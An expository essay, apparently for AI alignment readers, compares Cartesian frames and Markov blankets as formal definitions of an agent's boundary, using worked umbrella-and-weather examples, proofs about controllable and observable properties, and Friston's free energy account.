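# Cartesian Frames and Markov Blankets as Definitions of an Agent's Boundary

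## What a definition of an agent's boundary has to settle

An agent is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of some goal. People, animals, robots and trading programs are examples, and philosophers disagree about whether thermostats count. An agent's boundary is the division between the agent and everything else, including the interface through which the agent senses and acts. Researchers have worked out two formal definitions of this boundary in detail. A Cartesian frame is a chosen way of splitting the possible courses of the world into the agent's options and the environment's options. A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside.

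Physics contains no such division. A particle-by-particle description of a room does not mark where the person stops and the chair begins. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick is either part of what the person senses and acts with or another object in the room. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) repeats the example and adds one from machine learning. When a learning algorithm runs on a neural network, one can draw the boundary around the random number generator and all the layers, or around only the last few layers. The choice matters because the optimal policy (the best rule for choosing actions) can differ between the two boundaries.

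Decision theory still needs the division. Its basic method is to list the available actions, work out what each would lead to, and take the best. This assumes a function from actions to outcomes and an agent outside that function. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what goes wrong with this assumption. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Emmy is a robot inside the world she is trying to change, and her own choice is another fact about that world. Suppose Emmy knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take a ten-dollar bill and leave a five-dollar one. Taking the five then has probability zero, and the usual formula for its expected value divides zero by zero. Or suppose a second robot runs the same code as Emmy and has had the same experiences. She might think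 she controls both robots or only one, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known mathematical model of an ideal learner, is an Alexei. It exchanges actions, observations and rewards with its environment through fixed channels, and it is not made of the same stuff as that environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) formally stated the failures commonly attributed to AIXI as an embedded agent and proved that they occur, mainly for a variant that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

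Active inference needs a boundary for another reason. It is the account of action in Karl Friston's free energy principle, the theory that a persisting system with a Markov blanket can be described as inferring its surroundings. To apply that description, one must first say which states do the inferring and which states they infer. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), an engineering treatment, therefore begins by sorting all states into four groups: external states (the environment), internal states (the agent), and between them the sensory states that carry influence inward and the active states that carry it outward. Its later accounts of perception and planning depend on this sorting.

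### Three jobs for one definition

One use for a definition of the boundary is to find agents in a world described without any, such as by the positions of particles or a large table of measurements. The result should be a list of the agents and where each one ends. Beck and Ramstead (2025) built an algorithm of this kind in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. It tracks how small elements move and labels each, moment by moment, as part of an object's interior, its boundary or its environment. They tried it on Newton's cradle, a burning fuse and a simulated cell, among other systems. They also observe that most writing on the free energy principle specifies the blanket in advance without explaining how to discover it. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue more pointedly in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets* that one can compute a blanket in a network of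 variables only after labelling some variable as internal, and that labelling a different variable produces a different blanket.

A definition's second job is to say what an agent can do and know once the agent has been identified. It has to specify which facts about the world the agent can settle by its own choice and which facts it can take into account when choosing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explicitly takes this as its subject. It aims at "a calculus of what the agent could do" and leaves out what the agent wants and what it will in fact do. The same event can look different at different levels. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) uses the example of a corporation, which one can treat as a single agent, a set of departments or a crowd of employees, each with different options.

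Finally, a definition has to specify when something has crossed a boundary improperly. Salt can enter a living cell through channels in the membrane or through a puncture, but only the puncture damages the division between the cell and its surroundings. The definition therefore has to specify which routes across the boundary are proper, as well as where the boundary lies, and preferably how much passed by other routes. Andrew Critch attempts this with his measures of infiltration and exfiltration, which count the information that gets in or out without going through the proper part of the boundary.

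A definition can do one of these jobs without doing the others. Correlations among particles may reveal a cell without showing what else the cell could have done, and a list of options presupposes that somebody has already picked the agent. Garrabrant takes the agent's freedom to choose as his starting point, so it would be unfair to fault a Cartesian frame for failing to find agents. Markov blankets can fairly be tested on whether they find agents, because Friston (2013) argued in *Life as we know it* that any random dynamical system with a blanket and stable long-run averages will appear to maintain itself and to model its surroundings. This argument needs the blanket to belong to the system, and a blanket that depends on the analyst's labels would support a much weaker conclusion.

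### Possible worlds and the umbrella

Both definitions use a few mathematical ideas, and one example from *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* illustrates most of them. In it, a person either carries an umbrella or does not, and it either rains or does not.

A possible world is one complete way things could go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* describes the actual world as the "maximally inclusive situation encompassing all others". It is one of many worlds that could have been actual. The umbrella example needs only four worlds: umbrella and rain, umbrella and sun, no umbrella and rain, and no umbrella and sun. Each stands for a whole history but specifies only the weather and whether there is an umbrella.

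A state is the condition of a system at one moment, and a state space is the set of all the conditions the system could be in. A history is a path through state space. The difference between a state and a history matters here because Garrabrant divides up whole histories, while Friston in 2013 divided up the variables that describe a state.

A partition divides a set into parts so that every member falls into exactly one part. The weather partitions the four worlds into two rainy ones and two sunny ones, and the umbrella partitions them another way. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) treats factorization as the dual, or counterpart, of partition. To factorize a set is to write it as a product of independent coordinates, so that every combination of their values picks out exactly one member. Weather and umbrella together factorize the four worlds. If a law of nature ruled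 out carrying an umbrella in the sun, three worlds would remain, and the two coordinates would no longer factorize them because no world would match that combination. So saying that the agent chooses one thing, the environment chooses another, and any pairing is possible already makes a substantive claim about a set of worlds.

So far the example assigns no probabilities to the four worlds, so it doesn't specify how often it rains or whether people tend to carry umbrellas when it does.

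### Adding probabilities

The statistical version adds probabilities and a weather reading that the person consults. Rain has probability 0.3. The reading is right 9 times in 10, whether or not it rains. The person takes the umbrella if the reading indicates rain and leaves it at home if the reading indicates sun 8 times in 10, and does the opposite the other 2 times.

Weather, reading and umbrella are now random variables. A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on which world is actual. Formally, it is a function from worlds to values, with probabilities attached. The reading splits each of the four worlds in two, making eight. A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of values. Multiplying gives each probability here. For example, rain, a reading of rain and an umbrella occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216.

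| Weather | Reading | Umbrella | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain | Yes | 0.216 |
| Rain | Rain | No | 0.054 |
| Rain | Sun | Yes | 0.006 |
| Rain | Sun | No | 0.024 |
| Sun | Rain | Yes | 0.056 |
| Sun | Rain | No | 0.014 |
| Sun | Sun | Yes | 0.126 |
| Sun | Sun | No | 0.504 |

The table records how often the person takes the umbrella under each reading, but unlike the four worlds, it doesn't show whether the person could have done otherwise. Someone who deliberates every morning would produce the same table as a machine that hands out umbrellas at random in the same proportions.

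Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a further variable B if this holds once one already knows B:

$$P(X, Y \mid B) = P(X \mid B)\,P(Y \mid B)$$

In that case B screens X off from Y, a phrase that goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. For example, air pressure screens a barometer off from a storm. A falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but someone who already knows the exact air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer.

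Independence is all or nothing, and real systems seldom meet it exactly. Mutual information turns it into a matter of degree. It measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. Two separate tosses of a fair coin share zero bits, while a toss and an accurate report of it share one. The conditional version, I(X;Y | B), is zero exactly when B screens X off from Y, so a small positive value can measure how far a proposed boundary B falls short of this.

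### Causal graphs and the collider

Probabilities alone do not show what influences what. A causal graph shows this with arrows from direct causes to their effects, and in the standard kind no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The umbrella graph is a single chain from weather to reading to umbrella. It has no arrow straight from weather to umbrella because the person relies entirely on the reading. A person who also glanced out of the window would need that extra arrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out that whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes, so adding a variable between a cause and its effect may make that cause indirect. Whoever draws the graph therefore has some control over where an interface could go.

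The pattern of arrows that causes the most trouble is the collider, a variable that two arrows point to because it is a common effect of two causes. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* repeats Judea Pearl's example. A sprinkler comes on at random, regardless of the weather, so knowing whether it is on gives you no information about rain. Either the sprinkler or rain can wet the grass. If you see that the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, you can conclude that it rained. Once you know the common effect, learning about one cause gives you information about the other, even though the causes are independent.

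The umbrella example can produce the same effect. Suppose the person ignores the reading and tosses a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, so that umbrella and weather are independent, and gets wet exactly when it rains and the umbrella is at home. Anyone who learns that the person stayed dry, and then that it rained, can be certain that the person took the umbrella. This complicates the definition of a boundary, because adding a variable to the interface can make the separation between inside and outside worse if that variable is a collider between them.

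### Where the two answers come from

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Cartesian frames in 2020 in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems do what people intend. His 2021 paper with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild presents part of the theory to philosophers. Mathematically, a Cartesian frame is a Chu space, an older concept that Garrabrant interpreted in terms of agents. Pearl, a computer scientist, introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for the variables in a probabilistic network that one needs in order to draw conclusions about a variable of interest, so that one can ignore the rest. Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, later used it to define the boundary between an organism and its world. Bruineberg and colleagues trace that use to a 2012 paper by Friston and Ao, but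 treat *Life as we know it*, published a year later, as emblematic. They think the change was large enough to deserve a new name, and distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be features of the thing modelled.

### Four questions for the comparison

The first question in comparing the two definitions is whether a boundary already exists to be found or somebody chooses it. Abel and colleagues hold that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and they mention Markov blankets as one way to draw them. Beck and Ramstead want an algorithm that makes arbitrary, user-specified boundaries unnecessary.

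A definition also has to settle how the boundary changes over time. People put umbrellas down and cells replace their molecules, so a definition that ties the boundary to a fixed list of parts may stop picking out the agent, or may still include parts that no longer belong to it.

Determinism raises a different problem. If the weather reading were never wrong and the person always followed it, the weather, the reading and the umbrella would all carry the same information, and it is hard to see how a test of statistical independence could single out the reading as the interface. Emmy and her copy raise a related problem, because two robots running the same code on the same experiences will do the same thing however far apart they are.

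The last question is whether a definition can be applied in practice. Some AI safety proposals would have AI systems respect the boundaries of people and institutions. These proposals need a definition that can be used to tell when a boundary has been violated, in systems far more complex than a person with an umbrella.

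## Cartesian frames: the boundary as a chosen split of possible worlds

Decision theorists often set out a choice as a table, with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each way its surroundings could be, and an outcome in each cell. A Cartesian frame is a table of this kind with possible worlds in the cells. The boundary is the split between the agent's rows and the environment's columns. Garrabrant acknowledges that somebody has to choose the rows and columns, and he uses "frame" to mean one of many ways of dividing up the world.

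Garrabrant starts from options because he thinks the usual model of an agent assumes too much. Anyone who uses a model with fixed channels, such as AIXI, must first decide what the agent's output is. When a person speaks, the output could be the movement of the mouth or the words. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* avoids this choice by describing the agent in terms of the facts about the world it can force to be true or false. These can include facts about both the movement and the words, along with anything that follows from them. Inputs, outputs and time then have to be derived from the table. He hopes they will then depend less on exactly where one draws the boundary.

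The approach also fits an older idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whom Garrabrant and colleagues cite. He defined an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases".

### The definition

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

where A is the set of agent options, E is the set of environment options, and the dot is a function that takes one of each and returns a world. If the agent takes option a and the environment takes option e, the result is the world a · e.

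An option can be a whole policy. In *Time in Cartesian Frames*, for example, pushing a button every day for five years can count as a single option. The environment includes other people and their actions. Saying that the environment "chooses" a column means only that the agent does not determine which column holds.

The image of a frame is the set of worlds that appear somewhere in its table:

$$\mathrm{Image}(C) = \{\,w \in W : a \cdot e = w \text{ for some } a \in A,\ e \in E\,\}$$

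If two rows are identical, the two options have the same result whatever the environment does, and Garrabrant and colleagues treat them as the same act. They treat identical columns the same way. They call two frames that differ only in such duplicates "biextensionally equivalent" and seldom distinguish between them.

### The umbrella without sight of the weather

Suppose the person must decide about the umbrella without knowing the weather. There are two options on each side:

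| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **Leave it** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

A property of the world is a set Q of possible worlds. Having an umbrella, for example, is the set of the two worlds in the top row. The agent can ensure Q if some row lies entirely inside Q, and can prevent Q if some row lies entirely outside it:

$$Q \text{ is ensurable} \iff \exists a \in A\ \ \forall e \in E:\ a \cdot e \in Q$$

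$$Q \text{ is preventable} \iff \exists a \in A\ \ \forall e \in E:\ a \cdot e \notin Q$$

A property is controllable if the agent can both ensure it and prevent it. The four worlds in this example give sixteen properties, and Garrabrant lists seven of them as ensurable in his slides for an October 2020 talk. Only two are controllable: having an umbrella and not having one. The person can ensure "umbrella or sun" by taking the umbrella, for example, but can't prevent it, because that would need rain. Anything that follows from an ensurable property is also ensurable, but a property that follows from a controllable one may not be controllable.

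Observation needs a longer definition, because a frame contains no sensors. Garrabrant defines it by what the agent can condition a choice on. The agent can observe Q if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that matches one of them whenever Q holds and the other whenever Q fails. Formally, for every a₀ and a₁ in A there must be an a in A such that, for every e in E,

$$a \cdot e = \begin{cases} a_0 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \in Q \\ a_1 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \notin Q \end{cases}$$

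To observe rain, the person would need a row with "umbrella, rain" in the first column and "no umbrella, sun" in the second, but the table has no such row. The only observable properties are the trivial ones, which hold in every world or in none.

### The umbrella with sight of the weather

If the person can see the weather first, there are two more options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take umbrella** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
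| **Leave it** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Take it only if it rains** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Take it only if it is sunny** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Rain is now observable because, for any two rows, some row matches the first in the rain and the second in the sun. The person can still control whether there is an umbrella, and can now also control whether it matches the weather (umbrella in rain or none in sun). That makes four controllable properties, counting each property and its negation.

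The frame treats all four rows alike. The top two can be seen as basic actions and the others as policies built from them, but one could equally start from "match the weather" and "go against it" and build the constant options from those.

The definition of observation is strict. A person who relies on the weather reading that is right 9 times in 10 can observe the reading but not the rain, since no option makes carrying the umbrella depend on the rain itself. The same would be true if the reading were right 999 times in 1,000.

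The definition of control is just as strict. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds a third column in which a meteor hits the earth before the person is born. Every row then contains the same meteor world. No property can both include that world, as ensuring requires, and exclude it, as preventing requires, so the person controls nothing. The person can still ensure "umbrella, unless there was a meteor". Oddly, the meteor counts as observable, because every option gives the same result in that column, so any conditional policy is carried out there automatically. Deleting the column, an operation called "assuming", restores all four controllable properties. What an agent controls can therefore depend on whether whoever drew up the table included a remote possibility.

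### Nothing is both controllable and observable

In both umbrella tables, no property is both controllable and observable. Garrabrant proved this for every frame whose environment has at least one option.

He first shows that if Q is observable, every column lies entirely inside Q or entirely outside it. Suppose some column e were mixed, with a₀ · e outside Q and a₁ · e inside. Since Q is observable, the agent has an option a that matches a₀ where Q holds and a₁ where it fails. If a · e is in Q, it equals a₀ · e, which is outside Q. If a · e is outside Q, it equals a₁ · e, which is inside. Both cases are contradictory, so no column is mixed.

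Now suppose Q is also controllable. Then one row lies entirely inside Q and another entirely outside it. Any column crosses both rows, so it is mixed, which the previous step ruled out. The argument needs at least one column, so the environment must not be empty.

A similar argument shows that if the agent can both observe and ensure a property, that property must hold in every world in the image. Unmixed columns are not enough for observation, however. In the first umbrella table, each column is all rain or all sun, but the person lacks the options needed to observe the weather.

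Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, gave a second proof that explains more. It uses the product of two frames, where the agent picks a row in each frame's table, and the environment picks one of the tables and a column in it. A property is observable exactly when the frame is equivalent to a product of one frame where the property always holds and one where it never does. In the umbrella example, the rain and sun tables each have two rows and one column. Their product, with four rows and two columns, is the table for a person who sees the weather. In effect, a person who can observe rain is split into two agents, one guaranteed rain and the other guaranteed sun.

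If the agent of such a product can also ensure the property, it has an option that makes the property hold in every column. The table where the property never holds must then have no columns. If the agent can also prevent the property, the other table has no columns either, so the environment is empty.

Garrabrant sees a suggestion of time in the theorem, since what an agent observes has to come before what it controls.

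### Agents inside agents

The same tables can describe agents that overlap. In the corporation example, a personal assistant might be part of both the sales department and the corporation but not of the finance department. Ordinary game theory divides the world into separate players and has no direct way to represent this overlap.

To compare two frames over the same worlds, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), Garrabrant uses a pair of functions called a morphism. One function, g, turns each of C's agent options into one of D's. The other, h, turns each of D's environment options into one of C's. They must satisfy

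$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for all } a \in A,\ f \in F$$

so that both routes lead to the same world. If a morphism from C to D exists, everything C's agent can ensure, D's agent can ensure too. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway and then discovers a country road. There is a morphism from her old frame to her new one.

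The driver with two roads is also a subagent of the driver with three, because the driver with three becomes her by committing not to use the country road. A member of a team is a subagent in a different way. Let X be one member's options, Y the rest of the team's and Z the options of everything outside the team, with a function that sends each triple to a world. The team's frame has X × Y on the agent's side and Z on the environment's. Moving Y to the environment's side gives the member's frame, with X for the agent and Y × Z for the environment. The worlds and the function stay the same. Garrabrant calls this move "externalizing". He and his co-authors proved that every subagent relation breaks down into these two steps, in which the larger agent gives up some options and then hands part of the remaining choice to the environment.

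In the sum of two frames, the agent chooses which of the two frames' tables to play. Garrabrant first claimed that this agent controls exactly what the two original agents controlled between them, but withdrew the claim after Ramana Kumar found a counterexample with two worlds, x and y. One agent can guarantee x but can't rule it out, and the same is true of the other agent and y. Neither controls anything, because control requires being able to do both. An agent who chooses between their tables can guarantee either world, and therefore controls which one comes about.

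### Other frames on the same worlds

Swapping the agent and the environment in a frame turns its rows into columns and produces its dual. In the dual of the first umbrella table, the weather is the "agent" and controls whether it rains. The definition doesn't mark either side as the real agent. The two sides also limit each other, because the environment can't prevent anything the agent can ensure.

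One could instead treat the person and the weather together as a single agent, facing an environment with one option. This agent has four options, one for each world. It controls all fourteen properties that are neither impossible nor certain, and observes none of them.

A less obvious frame keeps the weather as the environment but gives the agent different options:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
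| **Match the weather** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **Go against it** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

This agent controls whether the umbrella suits the weather but can't guarantee having an umbrella. The frame contains the same four worlds as before, each exactly once. Four worlds can be sorted into two pairs in three ways: by umbrella, by weather, or by whether the two match. Any of the three can supply the rows, and either of the others can supply the columns. So six different two-by-two frames use each of these worlds once, even if we count frames that differ only in the order of their rows or columns as the same.

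Frames can also differ in how much detail their worlds contain. A function f from detailed worlds to coarser ones makes a frame coarser by replacing every entry w in its table with f(w). Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of someone who can ask for chocolate or not when the available snacks are only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If the worlds specify which snack the person gets, the columns for these four situations all differ. If the worlds specify only how much the person enjoys the snack, and the person likes both fruits equally, each orange column duplicates the corresponding apple column, leaving two distinct columns.

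Coarsening can also make a property observable, so what an agent can observe depends partly on the level of description. Suppose the umbrella worlds record whether the person looked out of the window, and only the two weather-dependent options involve looking. To observe rain, the person would need an option that leads to "umbrella, rain, didn't look" in the rain and "no umbrella, sun, didn't look" in the sun, but no option can do this because adapting to the weather requires looking. If the worlds omit whether the person looked, rain is observable again. *Time in Cartesian Frames* mentions a similar case, a prime detector for which primality becomes observable only when the worlds omit the machine's temperature.

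### How far a frame is a factorization

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes a frame as "effectively a way of factoring" the possible histories into agent and environment. But the definition does not require a strict factorization. Different pairs of agent and environment options may lead to the same world, and some worlds in W may not result from any pair.

The first umbrella table is a strict factorization, with four pairs and four worlds. The table for a person who sees the weather is not, because it has eight pairs and each world appears twice. The table with the meteor is not one either, because it has twelve pairs and only five worlds. Adding snow to W without adding it to any table would leave a world outside the image.

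Without this repetition, an agent with a real choice could observe nothing. If a property holds in one column and fails in another, then to observe it the agent needs, for any two different options a₀ and a₁, an option that matches a₀ in the first column and a₁ in the second. But if no world appears twice, only a₀ matches a₀ in any column, and only a₁ matches a₁, so no option can do both. This happens when the worlds record whether the person looked, since that table has eight pairs and eight different worlds. Observation in Garrabrant's sense is therefore possible only if the description of the worlds omits some of the differences between the agent's options.

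*Time in Cartesian Frames* suggests an intermediate condition, that the frame be a "partition into rectangles":

$$\text{if } a_0 \cdot e_0 = a_1 \cdot e_1, \text{ then } a_0 \cdot e_0 = a_0 \cdot e_1$$

Exchanging the two pairs shows that a₁ · e₀ must also be the same world. So if two pairs lead to the same world, swapping their environment options still leads to it. The cells containing any given world therefore form a rectangle if the rows and columns are in a suitable order.

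All three umbrella tables, including the one with the meteor, meet this condition. A table that records only whether the person gets wet does not:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Take umbrella** | dry | dry |
| **Leave it** | wet | dry |

The person stays dry with an umbrella in the rain and without one in the sun, so the condition would require the person to stay dry without one in the rain. The person gets wet in that case, so the frame fails the condition. "Dry" fills three cells in an L shape because this description merges outcomes that depend jointly on the two sides. Garrabrant takes the condition to mean roughly that the worlds are detailed enough to fit the split into A and E. The condition still allows repeated worlds and worlds outside the image. He suspects that much more can be proved about frames that meet it than about frames in general.

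### Objects and states

People usually think of a boundary as a line around some objects, such as the atoms in a body. Garrabrant has compared this directly with his own approach. Let R be a set of objects, each of which can be in various states, and let S be the set of all their joint states. Dividing the objects into those in the agent, a, and those in the environment, e, gives

$$R = a \sqcup e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad S = A \times E$$

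where A is the set of joint states of the agent's objects and E that of the environment's. The symbol ⊔ means that the two parts don't overlap. Garrabrant calls the left-hand side a boundary and the right-hand side a frame, so here "frame" means a strict factorization.

Every division of objects gives a factorization of states, but many factorizations don't arise this way. Suppose the objects are an umbrella, which is present or absent, and a sky, which is rainy or sunny. Of the six two-by-two frames, only two come from dividing these objects, one with the umbrella as the agent and one with the sky. In the other four, either the agent or the environment determines whether the umbrella matches the weather, which is not a property of either object alone.

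Garrabrant usually prefers to work with states, mainly because he thinks the world doesn't come with a list of parts. For a physical organism one can start from atoms, but there is no comparable starting point for a gene, a meme (an idea that spreads from person to person) or an algorithm. The same algorithm can run on different machines, so a line around one machine does not enclose the algorithm. He expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones, and wants a definition that covers them.

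He also argues that a list of objects already splits up the state space, perhaps wrongly, so anyone who starts from one has already done half the work of drawing the boundary. He concedes that this argument is weaker than it sounds, because identifying objects is a different task from drawing a line around some of them. And he wants to be able to use several frames at once, even when no single list of parts underlies them all. This was a change of mind, because his work on factored sets had largely been a search for one true underlying factorization.

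The argument about genes and algorithms seems to me the strongest of these, but the added generality also allows far more boundaries, almost all of which would look like gibberish to a person. Ten objects with two states each can be divided between an agent and an environment in 1,022 ways if each side gets at least one object. The number of ways to factorize their 1,024 joint states into an agent and an environment has more than 2,500 digits. Neither version includes an interface that belongs to both sides; Garrabrant later added one in his thick frames.

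### What a frame leaves out

A frame assigns no probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues list adding a probability measure over environments as future work. With such a measure, they could say that an agent maximizes expected utility. They expect utilities to be easier to add than probabilities.

A frame also omits what the agent will do. The person in the earlier statistical example follows the reading 8 times in 10, but a frame for that person would list the possible policies without recording this habit. Somebody who believes that earlier causes fix every choice may ask in what sense the other rows are possible. The theory doesn't explain this, because it assumes the freedom to choose. It also assumes a set of possible worlds, most of which never come about. This makes it hard to model an agent who is unsure of a mathematical fact, since the answer it wrongly considers possible may hold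 in no possible world. *Time in Cartesian Frames* describes the connection between frames and this kind of uncertainty as a major open problem.

Finally, the theory has no rule for choosing a frame. In Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, one frame can include the stick's movements among the agent's options, and another can put them in the environment. Externalizing the stick leads from the first frame to the second, and the calculus shows what the agent loses control of, but not which frame to prefer.

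## Markov blankets: the boundary as variables that screen inside from outside

A Markov blanket is defined using probabilities, which a Cartesian frame leaves out. One starts with a joint probability distribution over some variables, picks one or more as the inside, and looks for others that screen the inside off from all the remaining variables.

### Pearl's definition

A set of variables is a Markov blanket for the inside if

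$$p(\text{inside}, \text{outside} \mid \text{blanket}) = p(\text{inside} \mid \text{blanket})\;p(\text{outside} \mid \text{blanket})$$

where the outside is every variable in neither the inside nor the blanket. The work this saves can be considerable. Bruineberg and colleagues give the example of a network with 18 hidden variables. A standard method of estimating one of them averages over the other 17, but the one they pick has a blanket of only six, so the method can ignore the rest.

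If a causal graph has no loops, a simple recipe finds a blanket for any variable. It consists of the variable's direct causes (its parents), its direct effects (its children), and the other direct causes of those effects (its co-parents). To see why the recipe includes co-parents, add two variables to the umbrella graph. The season influences the weather, and the person gets wet exactly when it rains and the umbrella is at home:

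$$\text{season} \to \text{weather} \to \text{reading} \to \text{umbrella} \to \text{wet} \leftarrow \text{weather}$$

The umbrella's parent is the reading, its child is whether the person gets wet, and its co-parent is the weather. Given the reading, the weather and the umbrella share no information. But getting wet is a collider, so given both the reading and whether the person got wet, they share about 0.044 bits. If the blanket left out the weather, the season would therefore also be informative about the umbrella. So the recipe puts the weather, which most people would call part of the environment, into the umbrella's boundary.

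A Markov blanket need not be the smallest possible. If we leave out getting wet, the reading alone screens the umbrella off from the weather and the season. The reading and the weather together also form a blanket, with only the season outside. Some writers call the smallest blanket the "Markov boundary", while others, including Beck and Ramstead, use "Markov blanket" and "Markov boundary" interchangeably. The difference matters because a blanket that contains every variable except those inside satisfies the equation trivially, with nothing left to screen off. We therefore learn very little from the claim that a system has a Markov blanket unless we also limit what the blanket may contain.

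### The umbrella in numbers

Take the original example again, with the person's decision as the inside and the weather as the outside. Adding up the rows of the earlier probability table gives their joint distribution:

| | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 0.222 | 0.078 |
| **Sun** | 0.182 | 0.518 |

The person takes the umbrella with probability 0.404 overall. If the decision were independent of the weather, rain and an umbrella would occur together with probability 0.3 × 0.404, or about 0.121, but the table has 0.222. Putting the four cells into the formula for mutual information, in the order rain with and without the umbrella and then sun with and without it, gives

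$$I(\text{weather}; \text{umbrella}) = 0.194 - 0.093 - 0.116 + 0.162 = 0.147 \text{ bits}$$

Now suppose we know that the reading indicated rain. The person takes the umbrella with probability 0.8 whether it rains (0.216 out of 0.270) or not (0.056 out of 0.070). If the reading indicated sun, the probability is 0.2 in either weather. Once we know the reading, also knowing the weather doesn't help predict whether the person takes the umbrella. The information shared between the weather and the umbrella choice therefore falls to zero, and the reading is a Markov blanket.

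This calculation depends on the person's actual habits. Someone who always followed the reading would share about 0.456 bits with the weather, and someone who ignored it and tossed a coin would share none. All three people have the same options, so they have the same Cartesian frame.

The coin tosser also shows that the two definitions treat an interface differently. The coin tosser's decision is independent of the weather without any conditioning, so the smallest blanket is empty and excludes the reading. In the frame, the reading remains observable because the person could have used it. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) accept the empty blanket in general terms. They regard two unconditionally independent sets of states as two separate systems, not as a thing and its surroundings.

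### Friston's four kinds of state

Friston applies the idea to systems that change continuously under random disturbance. He divides their states into external states η, sensory states s, active states a and internal states μ, which change as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\dot{\eta} &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + \omega_\eta \\
\dot{s} &= f_s(\eta, s, a) + \omega_s \\
\dot{a} &= f_a(s, a, \mu) + \omega_a \\
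\dot{\mu} &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + \omega_\mu
\end{aligned}
$$

The dot means rate of change. Each f, called a flow, gives the systematic part of the change, and each ω is a random fluctuation independent of the others. Internal states do not appear in the first two lines, and external states do not appear in the last two. The inside and the outside can therefore affect each other only through the sensory and active states, which together make up the blanket.

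For a single-celled organism, Friston and his co-authors suggest treating the cell's contents as internal states, its surface as sensory states, and the protein filaments just under the surface as active states. The equations also let sensory states affect the outside directly. Friston and his co-authors welcome this because muscles lie under the skin and an animal does much of what it does to the world through its sense organs.

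### From a blanket to inference

The free energy principle adds an interpretation to this division. Each value of the blanket has a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If different blanket values have different most likely internal states, one can pair each of those internal states with the distribution for the same blanket value and say that the internal state encodes a belief about the outside.

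The umbrella example shows the pairing. After a reading of rain, the person most likely takes the umbrella, and the chance of rain is 79%. After a reading of sun, the person most likely leaves the umbrella, and the chance is about 5%. So "take the umbrella" can stand for a 79% chance of rain. The pairing uses the most likely decision, not the actual one, so a neighbour who sees only that the person has an umbrella should put the chance of rain at 55%.

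The pairing is easy to obtain. A person who does the opposite of what the reading suggests 8 times in 10 also has one, where leaving the umbrella at home stands for a 79% chance of rain. Someone who usually takes the umbrella regardless of the reading doesn't have one, because the most likely decision is the same for both readings.

Free energy comes in when one asks how internal states change. Write q for the distribution over external states that the internal states encode. The variational free energy is

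$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(\eta)\,\big\|\,p(\eta \mid s, a, \mu)\,\big] - \ln p(s, a, \mu)$$

The first term measures how far q is from the correct distribution given the system's own states, and it is never negative. The second is the surprisal of those states, which is larger the less probable they are. In their basic derivation, Friston and his co-authors define q to be the correct distribution, so the first term is zero and free energy equals surprisal. A system whose internal and active states tend towards their most probable values is therefore reducing its free energy, and it can be described as inferring what lies outside and acting on the result. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston concludes that any "particle" (his word for internal states plus their blanket) will appear to resist the dispersion of its blanket by approximate Bayesian inference.

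"Appear" is important here. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) use "belief" in *On Bayesian Mechanics* only for a probability distribution, without implying that the system holds anything to be true. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) point out in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* that an outside observer can measure only the blanket, and so can say only that the inside "looks as if" it infers.

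### Three conditions under one name

Writers on the free energy principle have used "Markov blanket" for three conditions that need not hold together.

- **Missing causal links.** Neither the inside nor the outside appears in the other's equation of motion. If the blanket consists of fixed nodes that cut a given causal graph in two, it is a structural blanket.
- **Independence at one moment.** The system has reached a steady state, in which the probabilities of its states no longer change, and the inside and outside are independent given the blanket's present value.
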